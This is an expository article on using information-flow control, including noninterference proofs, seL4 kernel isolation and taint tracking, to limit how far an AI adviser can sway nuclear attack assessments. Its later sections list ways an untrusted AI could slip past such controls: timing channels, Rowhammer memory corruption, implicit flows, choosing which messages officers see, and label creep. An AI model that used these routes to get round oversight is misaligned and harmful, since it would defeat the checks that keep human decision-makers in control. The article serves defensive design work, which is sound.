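# Using information-flow control to limit an AI adviser's influence on nuclear decisions

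## What it means to limit an AI adviser's influence on a nuclear decision

Information-flow control is a branch of computer security that studies which information can affect which results. Programmers mostly use it to protect secrets, such as by showing that a password cannot leak onto a web page. It works equally well for showing that untrusted input cannot change an important result. This matters for nuclear weapons because militaries are starting to put AI systems near the people who would have to judge whether an attack is real.

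An advisory AI is a machine-learning system that produces output for people in the decision chain to read and has no connection to any launch function. It can still affect the orders an officer or a president gives by changing what they believe. Limiting its influence means limiting how much its messages can change the decision, and anyone who claims to have done this should be able to show it.

### From the sensor to the weapon

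Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack, support the decision and carry the order. In the United States it is less a system than a crowd of them. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, give an estimate of more than 200 separate ground, space and airborne systems, most of which also serve conventional forces. Reduced to its main steps, the chain runs as follows:

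1. Satellites and radars pick up a launch, and software works out the missile's track.
2. Operators check the report, and officers combine it with intelligence and other sensor data to assess whether an attack is under way.
3. If they think it may be, senior commanders and advisers confer with the head of state.
4. The head of state decides.
5. Staff turn the decision into an order that carries codes, and the crews who receive it check the codes to make sure the order is authentic.
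6. The crews arm and release the weapon.

Every nuclear state needs some version of these steps, but the arrangements vary considerably. The United States and Russia run large, old networks under a single decision-maker, according to Saltini and colleagues, while India and Pakistan give authority to bodies chaired by their prime ministers.

General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US nuclear forces, summarized the purpose of NC3 in a sentence that Saltini and colleagues quote: "know when to shoot", know that the order is authentic, and know when to stop. Codes and machines can settle whether an order is authentic, but knowing when to shoot depends on what people believe.

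### What safety engineering isolates

Nuclear engineers use "surety" to mean keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a US Department of Defense handbook, states that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and must never detonate otherwise. A function such as authorising or arming is surety-critical if its failure could cause unauthorised or accidental nuclear use or block a valid order.

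Engineers protect these functions largely through isolation. Inside a US warhead, an "exclusion zone" surrounds the detonation system and stops electrical energy from reaching it. Energy can enter only through a strong link, a mechanism such as a motorised switch that stays open until the arming system closes it. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety*, an unofficial reference page from 1997, compares the zone to a moat and the strong link to its drawbridge. Sandia National Laboratories designed the first strong links in the 1960s. Two further principles support the isolation. A strong link should respond only to a signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate, and in an accident such as a fire, other vital parts should fail harmlessly before the strong link fails.

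None of this needs machine learning, and a state can choose to keep it out. If equipment is specified precisely enough, engineers can even prove that the AI's output does not affect what the equipment does.

An authentic order can rest on a false belief. The codes establish who sent the order, and the strong link closes when it receives the right arming signal. Both would work as designed if a president had mistakenly confirmed an attack, and they should, because equipment that blocked valid orders would fail the "always" half of the surety rule. The isolation therefore covers the last two steps of the chain but not the first four.

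AI is already entering use in those earlier steps. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe missile-warning systems that use fixed rules to identify a launch and then pass the result to human operators for validation. They also describe Pathfinder, a North American Aerospace Defense Command tool that combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture, and they class it as machine learning. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, also reports that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI and that decision-support tools might come next. Saltini and colleagues expect AI in NC3 to be used mainly for warning and decision support, and less for targeting. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that advances in AI could change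 how warning information is "processed, verified and presented". A person who has to decide in minutes sees little beyond what other people or machines have processed and presented.

### The route through belief

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has made the fullest case that this indirect route deserves more attention than automated launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) starts from the observation that a nuclear decision comes at the end of a long process. Many of the systems that feed this process, such as surveillance sensors, conventional weapons and planning software, are not nuclear systems. As of September 2025, he had seen no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures, but he thought its use in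 the neighbouring systems was almost certain.

The argument continues with an analyst who uses a language model on a conventional problem. The answer goes into a broader assessment, which then goes into nuclear planning, sometimes with no note of where the answer came from. Any errors in the answer are passed on too. The decision-makers may not know that AI contributed to their picture of events, and under stress and time pressure they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. An adversary who understands this can plant false inputs, such as a forged video of a leader's statement.

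A year later, Shanahan's emphasis had moved further in this direction. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) told a Washington audience that the gravest risks may come from AI speeding up decisions, acting on people's behalf and "shaping what commanders believe to be true", rather than from giving AI authority over weapons. Slovic and Lin (2026) raise a similar concern in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, drawing on the psychology of decisions. They worry that current systems amplify human blind spots and overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis.

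It seems hard to dispute that an AI adviser can influence a nuclear decision through the officers who read its output, since advice that could not change anyone's mind would not be worth buying. Shanahan argues from the structure of the system and from experience, and he does not estimate how often AI output would change a nuclear assessment, or by how much. One of his supporting points, his 2025 judgment that language models were too brittle and opaque for intelligence work that bears on nuclear decisions, is now dated because models have improved greatly. The improvement does not remove the influence, because officers will believe a better adviser more often, including when it is wrong.

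One objection to limiting an AI adviser's influence is that presidents have always relied on fallible analysts and faulty machines, and that good AI advice could prevent a war by exposing a false alarm. Shanahan accepts part of this objection and lists better early warning and more consistent tracking among AI's possible stabilising effects. A rule that stops a mistaken assessment from confirming a false alarm may therefore also stop a correct one from exposing it. The argument for a limit is that states should choose how much influence to allow, and at present an AI adviser can gain influence without anyone having chosen to allow it.

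### What governments have promised

Political commitments have mostly concerned who decides. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser called it the first such statement by the two countries, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), and Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the point. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the US Treasury secretary's account that they agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act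 autonomously in major military actions. An AI adviser neither decides nor acts, so it can be highly persuasive and still comply with both agreements.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made an earlier, broader commitment in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the early steps of the chain. But Shanahan, who quotes the sentence in an endnote to the 2025 article, notes that the paper does not mention AI. He adds that a draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI contained nearly the same phrase, and that the final version dropped it along with every reference to nuclear weapons.

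US Strategic Command came closest to joining the two ideas. In its 2025 posture statement, which Mishra and Reiner quote, the command pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. It also committed to using AI to speed up human decision-making, so it evidently expected AI to do some of the informing. Read strictly, the pledge means that people control the content that reaches the president, but it could also mean only that someone reads the content before passing it on, which would limit the AI's influence very little.

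The gap between principle and practice is now a common complaint. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI is entering nuclear systems before the frameworks needed to manage it are ready.

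### A duty officer with two reports

An invented example, far simpler than any real warning centre, shows what such a safeguard would have to do. A duty officer reads two documents. Document S is a sensor report produced by software that follows fixed rules, with no machine learning at any stage. Document A is a language model's assessment of what the adversary intends. The officer then makes decision D, which is either "attack confirmed" or "not confirmed". If the officer confirms an attack and the head of state orders a response, the order travels through equipment that takes no AI input. The officer represents everyone who might read the AI's advice before an order is given.

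Now suppose that S is ambiguous because a satellite has registered a flash but the radars have detected nothing yet. If A describes a probable exercise, the officer writes "not confirmed". If A describes a probable first strike, the officer writes "attack confirmed". Nothing else differs between the two cases, so the language model's message determines the outcome. Both cases still satisfy the Biden-Xi statement and the loose reading of Strategic Command's pledge, because a human reads the reports and decides, and no machine acts by itself.

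### Labels, secrecy and trust

Information-flow control starts by labelling each piece of information. Here, information is "trusted" if somebody has approved letting it determine the decision, and "untrusted" otherwise. The label doesn't depend on whether the information is true, so S is trusted even though a radar malfunction could make it wrong, and A is untrusted although it may be right.

Labels are ordered, and the order determines where information may flow. Trusted information may flow anywhere, since it does no harm for a press release to depend on a good radar track. Untrusted information may not flow into anything that has to be trusted. When two pieces of information are combined, the result takes the lower of their labels, so a summary that draws on both S and A is untrusted even if most of its sentences come from S.

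An analyst also has to specify a source, the point where labelled information enters the system, and a sink, the point where its influence matters. The claim that "the AI has no influence" may be true and provable when the sink is the launch equipment, but false for the same installation when the sink is D. Anyone who hears that an AI has no role in nuclear launch should ask which of these sinks the speaker means.

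The example assumes that the officer's source S contains no AI output, but a real report that had passed through a tool like Pathfinder would contain machine-learning output even before a language model processed it. Whoever labels such a report "trusted" must either trace it back to the sensors or approve the fusion software on its own merits.

Trust is a different property from secrecy, though people who handle classified material can easily run them together. Secrecy is about where information goes. Integrity, the usual term in computer security for the trust side, is about what a result depends on. All four combinations occur:

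| Information | Secrecy | Integrity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classified radar track | Secret | Trusted |
| Language model's assessment on a classified network | Secret | Untrusted |
| Official time signal | Public | Trusted |
| Anonymous social-media post | Public | Untrusted |

In the Bell–LaPadula model, the classic scheme for secrecy, people may not read documents above their clearance or copy secrets into documents below it. Kenneth Biba reversed these rules in the 1970s to protect integrity. In his scheme, someone doing trusted work may not read less trusted material, and someone doing less trusted work may not write into more trusted material. Because D has to be trusted, Biba's rule bars the duty officer from reading A at all.

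Few organisations can work under rules that strict, so both schemes need exceptions. Declassification deliberately lets secret information flow to people not cleared for it, and endorsement deliberately lets untrusted information count as trusted. The AI adviser poses an endorsement problem, because A needs permission to count towards D. Strictly, it is not a declassification problem, since the officer may hold every clearance needed to read A, in which case nothing has leaked. A security office that checks only clearances would then find nothing wrong at the duty officer's desk, even if nobody had endorsed A.

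### Three things a limit could mean

Someone who sets out to limit the adviser could be aiming at any of three goals, and they call for different evidence.

The strictest limit is no influence, meaning that D is the same whatever A contains. Computer scientists call the formal version of this noninterference. The obvious way to achieve it is to keep A from the duty officer until D is final. That makes A useless for this decision, though staff could still use it for others, such as whether to open a line to the adversary's capital.

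A weaker goal is to let A influence D only by a stated route. For example, the rule might be that A can affect D only by leading the officer to request a second radar reading. This limits the route but not the strength of the effect. If the second reading takes ten minutes and the officer has eight, an assessment that prompts the request may determine D by using up the time.

The remaining goal is influence no larger than a stated amount. Influence here means the change in the probability of a decision when someone changes the AI's message and holds everything else fixed. Write p(S, A) for the probability that the officer confirms an attack after reading S and A. Replacing A with another message A′ then has an influence of

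|p(S, A) − p(S, A′)|

and a limit of ε requires this number to be at most ε for every sensor report and every pair of messages that the claim covers. Say that with the ambiguous S the officer would confirm 20 per cent of the time after reading "probable exercise" and 65 per cent of the time after reading "probable first strike". The influence is 0.45, and a claimed limit of 0.1 is false. The absolute value matters, because surety has two halves: an assessment that talks the officer out of confirming a real attack counts as much as one that talks the officer into confirming a false one.

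A limit of this kind restricts how much the adviser can affect the decision but not the path its influence takes, so a cautious state might also want to specify that path. The state would still have to choose ε, the size of the limit. Mathematics can show whether an installation meets a limit of one in a hundred, but the government has to decide whether that limit is tolerable for a nuclear decision.

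## Proving that the launch equipment does not depend on the AI

No influence at all is the easiest goal for a country to define exactly, and engineers can prove that some equipment meets it. Goguen and Meseguer introduced this definition, called noninterference, in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). They describe a computer as a machine that changes state as its users enter commands and shows each user some output.

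Treat the AI adviser as one user and the launch equipment as another. Take any sequence of commands the machine might receive, with sensor readings, orders and AI messages mixed together. Run the sequence once as it stands and once with every AI message deleted. If the equipment gets the same outputs both times, and would do so for every possible sequence, then the AI does not interfere with the equipment. Purdue University's *Noninterference and nondeducability*, a set of lecture slides, puts this in one line:

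View(w) = View(P(w))

Here w is the sequence of commands, P(w) is the same sequence without the AI's commands, and View is everything the equipment observes.

The slides also list the definition's assumptions: information enters only through commands, it leaves only through outputs, and the machine's starting state contains nothing sensitive. When the definition is applied to trust, the last assumption means that the machine must start without any AI-derived material. If a language model drafted an alarm threshold last year and a technician loaded it before start-up, deleting today's AI messages will not remove that threshold, and the equipment can pass the test while depending on a machine-learning system.

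For a single decision there is a simpler form. Let D be the output at the chosen sink, S the trusted input and a and a′ any two AI messages. Noninterference then requires

D(S, a) = D(S, a′) for every S and every pair a, a′.

This follows from the deletion test, because both sides must equal D(S, no message). The converse also holds, as long as silence counts as a possible message. If a is secret, the same equation means that nobody can learn anything about it by watching D, and if a is untrusted, it means that a cannot change D.

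### When chance plays a part

The equation assumes that the same inputs always produce the same output. If they don't, the probabilities have to match instead:

P(D = d | S, a) = P(D = d | S, a′) for every possible outcome d.

This is the limit on influence from the previous section with ε set to zero. Checking only that the same outcomes remain possible whatever the AI writes would be too weak, because a device could pass that check while releasing an order one time in a thousand after one message and 999 times in a thousand after another.

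Vague specifications cause a similar problem. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) describes a function meant to generate random numbers, whose specification lets it return any integer. A programmer could satisfy that specification with a function that returns a secret. Similarly, if the specification for launch equipment lets it "retry when convenient", a programmer could satisfy it while letting an AI message determine when the equipment retries.

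The AI's randomness does not invalidate the proof, because the definition of noninterference covers every message the model could send. An engineer can therefore prove noninterference for the equipment without understanding the model.

Both formulas hold S fixed because AI messages and launch orders would probably be correlated in a real war even if neither affected the other, since the same attack would prompt both. An auditor therefore can't establish interference just by finding such a correlation in the records. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean separates information flow from information sharing on similar grounds, and argues that an older definition, nondeducibility, describes sharing rather than flow.

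### A table small enough to check by hand

The duty officer's case shows how the answer depends on the sink. Suppose that the head of state orders a response whenever the officer confirms an attack, and that the order-carrying equipment sends whatever valid order it receives. With three possible sensor reports and two possible AI messages, there are six cases:

| Sensor report S | AI's message A | Officer's decision D | Valid order? | Equipment |
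| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet | "Exercise" | Not confirmed | No | Silent |
| Quiet | "First strike" | Not confirmed | No | Silent |
| Ambiguous | "Exercise" | Not confirmed | No | Silent |
| Ambiguous | "First strike" | Confirmed | Yes | Sends |
| Clear attack | "Exercise" | Confirmed | Yes | Sends |
| Clear attack | "First strike" | Confirmed | Yes | Sends |

We can check the equipment alone by grouping the rows by its trusted input, the order. Without a valid order, the equipment sends nothing under either AI message, and with one it sends under both, so it satisfies noninterference.

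We can check the whole installation, including the officer, by grouping the rows by S instead. The AI's message makes no difference when the sensors are quiet or clearly show an attack. But when S is ambiguous, "exercise" leads to silence and "first strike" leads to a launch order. Noninterference has to hold for every S, so this one pair of rows refutes it.

The table also shows that testers who tried only quiet skies and obvious attacks would wrongly conclude that the officer ignores the AI.

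### Why no single run can show it

Suppose the only record of an exercise is the fourth row, in which the sensors were ambiguous, the AI wrote "first strike" and the officer confirmed. We can't tell from this whether the AI changed the officer's decision, because the record does not include what the officer would have done if the AI had written "exercise".

Most safety requirements are easier to check than noninterference. "The equipment never sends without a valid code" applies to each run separately, so an inspector can refute it by finding one run that breaks it. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, a tutorial chapter, draws this contrast and concludes that a list of forbidden behaviours cannot capture security properties. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named the larger class hyperproperties. A hyperproperty classifies whole sets of runs as acceptable or unacceptable, rather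 than single runs as an ordinary property does. Refuting the basic form of noninterference requires two runs with the same trusted input and different AI messages.

A spotless operating history is weak evidence of noninterference, because real alerts do not repeat with only the AI's message changed. Engineers can run that comparison on software by restoring its earlier state and rerunning it with a different message, but they cannot do the same with an officer, who will remember the first message.

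Replaying software can find interference, but it can't rule it out, because there are far more possible messages than anyone could try. A proof needs a way to cover all of them together. Goguen and Meseguer developed one, called unwinding, and Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, sets it out in full. Call two states of the machine "alike" if the equipment cannot tell them apart. The engineer then proves three facts about single steps:

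1. Alike states give the equipment the same output.
2. Any command, entered in two alike states, leads to two alike states.
3. An AI command leads to a state that is alike to the one before it.

The proof compares two copies of the machine that start in the same state. One receives the full sequence of commands, and the other receives the same sequence without the AI's commands. The copies stay alike after a command that goes to both because of the second fact, and after an AI command that goes to only one because of the third. The equipment therefore ends up with the same output in both copies, however long the sequence is.

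### A machine-checked proof for a real kernel

Engineers have carried out such a proof for seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, and a microkernel is one whose designers moved everything they could out of it. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues reported a proof that covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. Earlier proofs had covered only simplified models of a kernel.

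A designer who uses seL4 this way divides the computer into partitions and writes a policy on which partitions may affect which others. The theorem applies to any two runs in which a chosen partition, the scheduler and every partition allowed to influence the chosen one start in the same state. Even if everything else differs, the chosen partition will have the same contents in both runs after any number of steps. So if the AI and the order-carrying software run in separate partitions, and the policy contains no path between them, the contents of the order-carrying partition do not depend on the AI.

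In their theorem, Murray and colleagues treat all programs outside the kernel as malicious and as working together to break the policy, with full knowledge of the kernel's code. The result therefore does not weaken as AI models become more capable, provided that its assumptions hold.

The proof took the team 21 months and about 51 person-months of work, in addition to the roughly 25 person-years spent on an earlier proof that the C code meets its specification. About 23 of the 51 person-months went into making the specification more deterministic, to close the kind of loophole that Buckley and colleagues illustrate with the random-number function. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked the finished proof, which ran to 27,756 lines.

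The work also uncovered channels that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so the effect of one partition deleting its reference could depend on whether another partition still held one. The team closed this channel with a configuration rule that requires a spare copy of each shared reference to be stored at start-up where no program can delete it.

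An earlier proof, *seL4 enforces integrity*, shows that programs cannot change data without authority. By itself, this does not prove that launch equipment is independent of the AI, because order-carrying software with permission to read the AI's messages could depend on them completely, even if the AI never altered anything outside its own partition. The information-flow theorem rules this out when the policy allows no such reading. A third proof, of availability, matters for the "always" half of surety. A talk abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026) describes it as preventing one application from interfering with another's access to resources.

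Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, mentions autonomous aircraft, electric cars and unspecified national security systems among the kernel's uses. Its designers did not build it for nuclear weapons, but the proof is good evidence that engineers can establish noninterference for working code and not only for diagrams.

### What the kernel proof leaves out

A designer has to write the policy, and the theorem does not protect against a bad one. If the designer permits a channel from the AI to the order-carrying software, seL4 will allow that channel.

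The proof also rests on assumptions about the machine. According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, it currently assumes that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on Arm processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the management of caches, and the hardware are all correct. It also assumes that devices that can write directly to memory are absent or work correctly. In 2013 the proof assumed a correct compiler too, but an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output for some processors.

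The guarantees vary by processor. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists only functional correctness, and no information-flow proof, for 64-bit x86, the design found in most desktop computers. The foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm was finished in 2026. Heiser adds that the verification applies only when the kernel runs on a single processor core.

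Faults do turn up in these areas. The kernel's July 2026 release fixed a potential crash in cache maintenance on older Arm processors (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release*, 2026). A later release fixed problems in code outside the proofs, including some that Anthropic had reported. These faults don't refute the theorem, because they lay in parts that it assumes are correct, but a crash in launch equipment could still block a valid order.

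A hostile program might also deliberately violate one of the proof's assumptions. Heiser gives the example of Rowhammer, in which software accesses memory so intensively that the hardware misbehaves. If an AI running on the same chip as the order-carrying software could corrupt memory this way, it would not need to find a flaw in the proof, because the proof holds only if memory works correctly.

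Timing is probably the most important omission from the 2013 theorem. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which programs often share. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, shows how one program's use of the cache can push out another's data and slow that program down. The theorem still holds in this case because the contents of the slower program's memory are unchanged. Murray and colleagues also note that a program can overrun its time slice by calling the kernel just before the slice ends.

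People who protect secrets worry about such delays because a spy can measure them, but for launch equipment the concern is the delay itself. A few microseconds seem unlikely to matter unless the equipment discards any order that misses a deadline. In that case, an AI that can slow the equipment might cause it to discard a valid order.

The proposed remedy is time protection. The kernel gives each program its own part of the larger caches, wipes the smaller ones when it switches programs, and then waits until a fixed time has passed, so that the length of the wipe reveals nothing. Buckley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet proved a kernel free of timing channels. The work on seL4 was still under way as of September 2026, though *Where are we with time protection?* (Sison, 2026) reported that a new approach had removed the main cause of damage to the existing proofs.

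A state could avoid most of these difficulties by running the AI on a separate computer with no connection to the launch equipment. The claim would then depend on inspecting the wiring and checking what people load onto each machine. Separate computers seem the better choice for the last steps of the chain. A verified kernel is more useful where trusted and untrusted software must share a machine, as they might on an officer's workstation that displays both S and A.

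### Why useful advice must interfere

None of these proofs can extend to the decision itself if the advice is any good. The argument takes two lines:

1. If the advice improves the decision in some situation S, then there is a message a for which D(S, a) ≠ D(S, no message).
2. Noninterference requires D(S, a) = D(S, a′) for every pair of messages, including silence, so it fails.

The argument does not depend on assumptions about language models, officers or nuclear weapons, so advances in engineering cannot change its conclusion. It also applies when the advice only changes the probability of a correct decision. If the advice raises that probability from 90 to 91 per cent, the probabilistic form of noninterference fails because the two probabilities differ.

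The proof compares a correct message with silence, and if the correct message helped, the decision changed. The proof therefore holds even without the pairs in the definition that a designer might call unrealistic, such as those that count the officer's reaction to "first strike" during an exercise, when a well-built model would never write it. False messages are still worth counting in practice, because a state limits its adviser partly in case the model makes a mistake or an adversary tampers with it.

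An AI adviser can be useful without affecting D. It could inform other decisions, or help the officer reach the same decision sooner. In the second case, noninterference holds if D is only the words "confirmed" or "not confirmed", but fails if D also includes the time of the decision. Anyone claiming noninterference should therefore state whether D includes the time.

The converse does not hold. Interference does not show that the AI gives good advice, because bad advice changes decisions too. The two lines rule out only the sales pitch that the AI will improve the attack assessment without influencing it.

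### Allowing influence only through the officer

A state that wants useful advice from an AI might allow it to influence the launch equipment only through the orders of an officer it advises. Ordinary noninterference cannot express this policy. A rule that the AI must not interfere with the equipment also forbids influence through the officer, while dropping the rule allows the AI to send commands to the equipment directly.

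Rushby illustrates the problem with an encryption device. Messages enter on one side, and the device encrypts their contents while a bypass carries the addresses across in plain text, because the network needs to read them. Everything that leaves the device depends on what came in, so the two sides interfere. The designer wants to prove that nothing crosses except through the encryption unit or the bypass. Such a policy is "intransitive" because it lets A affect B and B affect C, but does not let A affect C directly.

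Goguen and Meseguer tried to cover such policies in 1982, but their method was wrong, as they recognised in a later paper. By Rushby's account, Haigh and Young found the first satisfactory definition. They changed the deletion rule so that the test deletes an AI message only if the officer takes no action after it. Two sequences show the effect:

- The AI sends a message, the officer enters an order, and the equipment acts. The message stays in the sequence, because the officer may have used it.
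- The officer enters an order, the AI sends a message, and the equipment acts. The message is now deleted, and the equipment must do exactly what it would have done without it.

So an AI message that arrives after the officer's last action cannot cancel or alter the order. Rushby kept this definition but argued that Haigh and Young's method of proving it was unsound, and supplied a new, computer-checked method. The new method relaxes the second of the three facts about single steps. A command's effect on the equipment may now depend on information visible to the person entering the command, as well as information visible to the equipment. This lets the officer read A and then act on it.

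Ron van der Meyden later found a gap in the definition itself. It can accept systems that leak the order in which events happened, as *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (Eggert and van der Meyden, 2018) explains. In a nuclear version of the problem, two AI advisers would each write to a different officer, and the equipment would need an entry from both. Neither officer knows which adviser wrote first. If the equipment's behavior depended on that order, the advisers would be influencing it through information that neither officer had passed on. The deletion rule does not detect this because an officer acts after each message, so the rule deletes neither.

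Van der Meyden's stricter definition, TA-security, rules it out. Each time someone acts, the equipment may receive information only about the action and whatever that person was permitted to know at that moment. Rushby's method of proof also establishes this stricter property, so an engineer who has used it doesn't need to start again. *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (2013) shows that one competing definition is undecidable, so no program can correctly judge every system against it. Anyone who claims to have proved that "the AI acts only through the officer" should say which definition they used.

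The seL4 theorem is a variant of intransitive noninterference, so the tools for this kind of claim already exist. A designer could put the AI, the officer's terminal and the order-carrying software in three partitions, and allow information to flow only from the AI to the terminal and from the terminal to that software. The theorem would then guarantee that the AI can influence the order-carrying software only through the terminal. But if software on the terminal copied the AI's recommendation into the order form and submitted it, the influence would follow the permitted route without the officer doing anything. The designer would have to show separately that only a person can enter an order at the terminal.

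Even with a sound terminal, intransitive noninterference does not restrict what the officer does with the advice. In a footnote about the encryption device, Rushby calls it "a separate problem" to specify what the components in the middle must do. An engineer can solve that problem for an encryption unit by writing another specification, but an officer needs rules on when AI material may count towards the decision, and there must be some way of knowing whether the officer follows them. The proof that nothing bypasses the officer would remain valid even if the officer in the table were replaced with one who confirms an attack whenever the AI writes "first strike", including when the sensors are quiet.

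## Tracing AI-derived material through software and staff work

Any rule on how an officer may use AI material depends on someone knowing which material came from an AI. That is easy when the language model's assessment arrives as a separate document, as A does in the duty officer's case, but much harder once analysts and programs have summarised, merged and reformatted it several times. The usual tool for this problem in computer security is taint tracking, which marks data from an untrusted source and carries the mark to everything computed from it. Programmers use it, for example, to check whether text a stranger types into a web form can end up inside a database command.

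### Mark, join and check

The method has three steps, and they apply to office documents as well as to program variables:

1. **Mark at the source.** When the language model produces A, the software attaches the label "untrusted" to it.
2. **Join labels when data combine.** If a program merges S and A into a one-page brief, the brief is untrusted, and so is a slide made from it.
3. **Check at the sink.** When somebody attaches the slide to the form that records D, the software reads the label and then blocks the form, warns the officer or asks for approval.

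The second step is the most difficult. If a single program merges documents without copying their labels, every later program will treat the AI-derived material in them as trusted. A cautious designer can instead treat anything without a label as untrusted. A lost label then causes a needless warning rather than a missed one, but there will be many more warnings.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) defines a taint label with three parts: the identity of the event that produced the data, the time of that event, and the tracker's confidence score, from 0 to 1. The identity is particularly useful in intelligence work because it lets a reader see when two reports that seem to confirm each other both come from the same AI message.

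Taint tracking is closely related to noninterference. An unmarked result is guaranteed not to depend on the AI's message, but only if the tracker catches every way the message can affect the result. A mark shows only that the AI may have had an influence. For example, a program that multiplies an untrusted number by zero always returns zero, but most trackers will mark the zero as untrusted.

### Influence that copies nothing

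Some flows are much harder to catch than others. In this short program, the first two lines read a trusted radar report and an untrusted AI message:

```
radar  = read_radar()          # trusted
advice = ask_model()           # untrusted

brief  = radar + advice        # explicit flow

alert  = "low"
if advice == "first strike":
    alert = "high"             # implicit flow
```

The brief contains the AI's words, so any tracker that follows copied data will mark it. This is an explicit flow. The alert level contains none of the AI's words, because the programmer typed both "low" and "high", but it still depends entirely on the AI's message. This is an implicit flow, in which influence passes through a choice, an omission or a delay.

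A tracker can catch some of this indirect influence by marking every value the program sets inside a branch whose condition is marked. Suppose the alert level starts at "low", and the program raises it to "high" if the AI writes "first strike". When the AI writes that, the program enters the branch and the tracker marks "high" as untrusted. If the AI writes "exercise" instead, the program skips the branch and no instruction changes the alert level. A tracker that only monitors the running program therefore leaves "low" unmarked, even though a different message would have changed it to "high". To catch this case, a tool has to analyze the code before it runs and mark every variable that either outcome of the condition could change.

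Information can also flow from an AI to staff through what the AI doesn't flag. Suppose a language model screens 40 intercepted messages for signs of preparations for an attack. It flags three, and the officer has time to read only those. The other 37 include an announcement of a military exercise. The messages the officer read were all originals written by people, with no AI text in them. The officer's picture of the situation still depended on the AI, because the officer would have read the exercise announcement if the model had flagged it.

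If an AI decides which of 40 human-written messages an officer sees first, staff who mark only the documents that contain AI text will miss its influence. A correct record would show the AI's role in ordering the messages on all 40 of them. A tracker that accounts for implicit flows like this one will therefore mark a great deal of material.

### Label creep

Label creep is the spread of a restrictive label until nearly everything carries it and the label no longer distinguishes anything. Ordinary staff work produces it quickly, even when nobody makes a mistake.

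Take eight reports, one of which is AI-derived. A first group of analysts writes summaries, each based on three different reports out of the eight. The chance that a summary includes the AI-derived one is three in eight, or about 38 per cent. A second group then writes summaries that each draw on three of the first group's, and a third group does the same with the second group's. If these later draws are independent, and m is the share of marked items in one round, the share in the next round is

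1 − (1 − m)³

because a summary escapes the mark only if all three of its sources are unmarked.

| Round | Summaries that carry the mark | Average share of material from the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original reports | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| First summaries | 38% | 12.5% |
| Second summaries | 76% | 12.5% |
| Third summaries | 99% | 12.5% |

The last column assumes that every summary gives its three sources equal space. The AI's average contribution therefore stays constant, while the mark spreads from one document in eight to nearly all of them. The exact figures depend on which sources the analysts choose. If the first group drew from a long stream of reports, one in eight of them AI-derived, the shares of marked documents would be 33, 70 and 97 per cent.

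Creep also hides false corroboration. In the second round, about 32 per cent of summaries have at least two sources that trace back to the single AI-derived report. A reader of such a summary might conclude that two independent analysts had reached the same view. A label that identified the original report would correct that impression, but a bare "untrusted" stamp would not, because most documents carry one.

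Marking individual claims instead of whole documents would limit label creep. If each claim in a summary came from exactly one report, one claim in eight would carry the mark in every round, and the mark would stay informative. But claim-level marking works only for explicit flows. An analyst who has read an AI assessment predicting a first strike may describe the radar track as "consistent with an attack" when it is equally consistent with a satellite launch. That claim would go unmarked because its footnote would cite the radar. Marking the whole document would catch the AI's influence but bring back the creep.

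### What each kind of error costs

A simple calculation seems to favour marking almost everything. Let q be the probability that an item depends on the AI, U the cost of leaving a dependent item unmarked and O the cost of marking an independent one. Marking is worthwhile when

q > O / (O + U).

If a missed mark is 99 times as harmful as a needless one, staff should mark anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of depending on the AI. In a nuclear decision the ratio could be far higher, which would push the threshold close to zero.

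The calculation treats O as fixed, but O rises as needless marks accumulate. The first needless mark takes an officer a minute to check. When 99 of 100 summaries are marked, an officer told to check every marked item cannot do so in eight minutes, and will probably start ignoring the marks, including the correct ones. If the software blocks marked items rather than just warning about them, excessive marking could also keep a valid attack assessment out of the decision, which would violate the "always" half of the surety rule.

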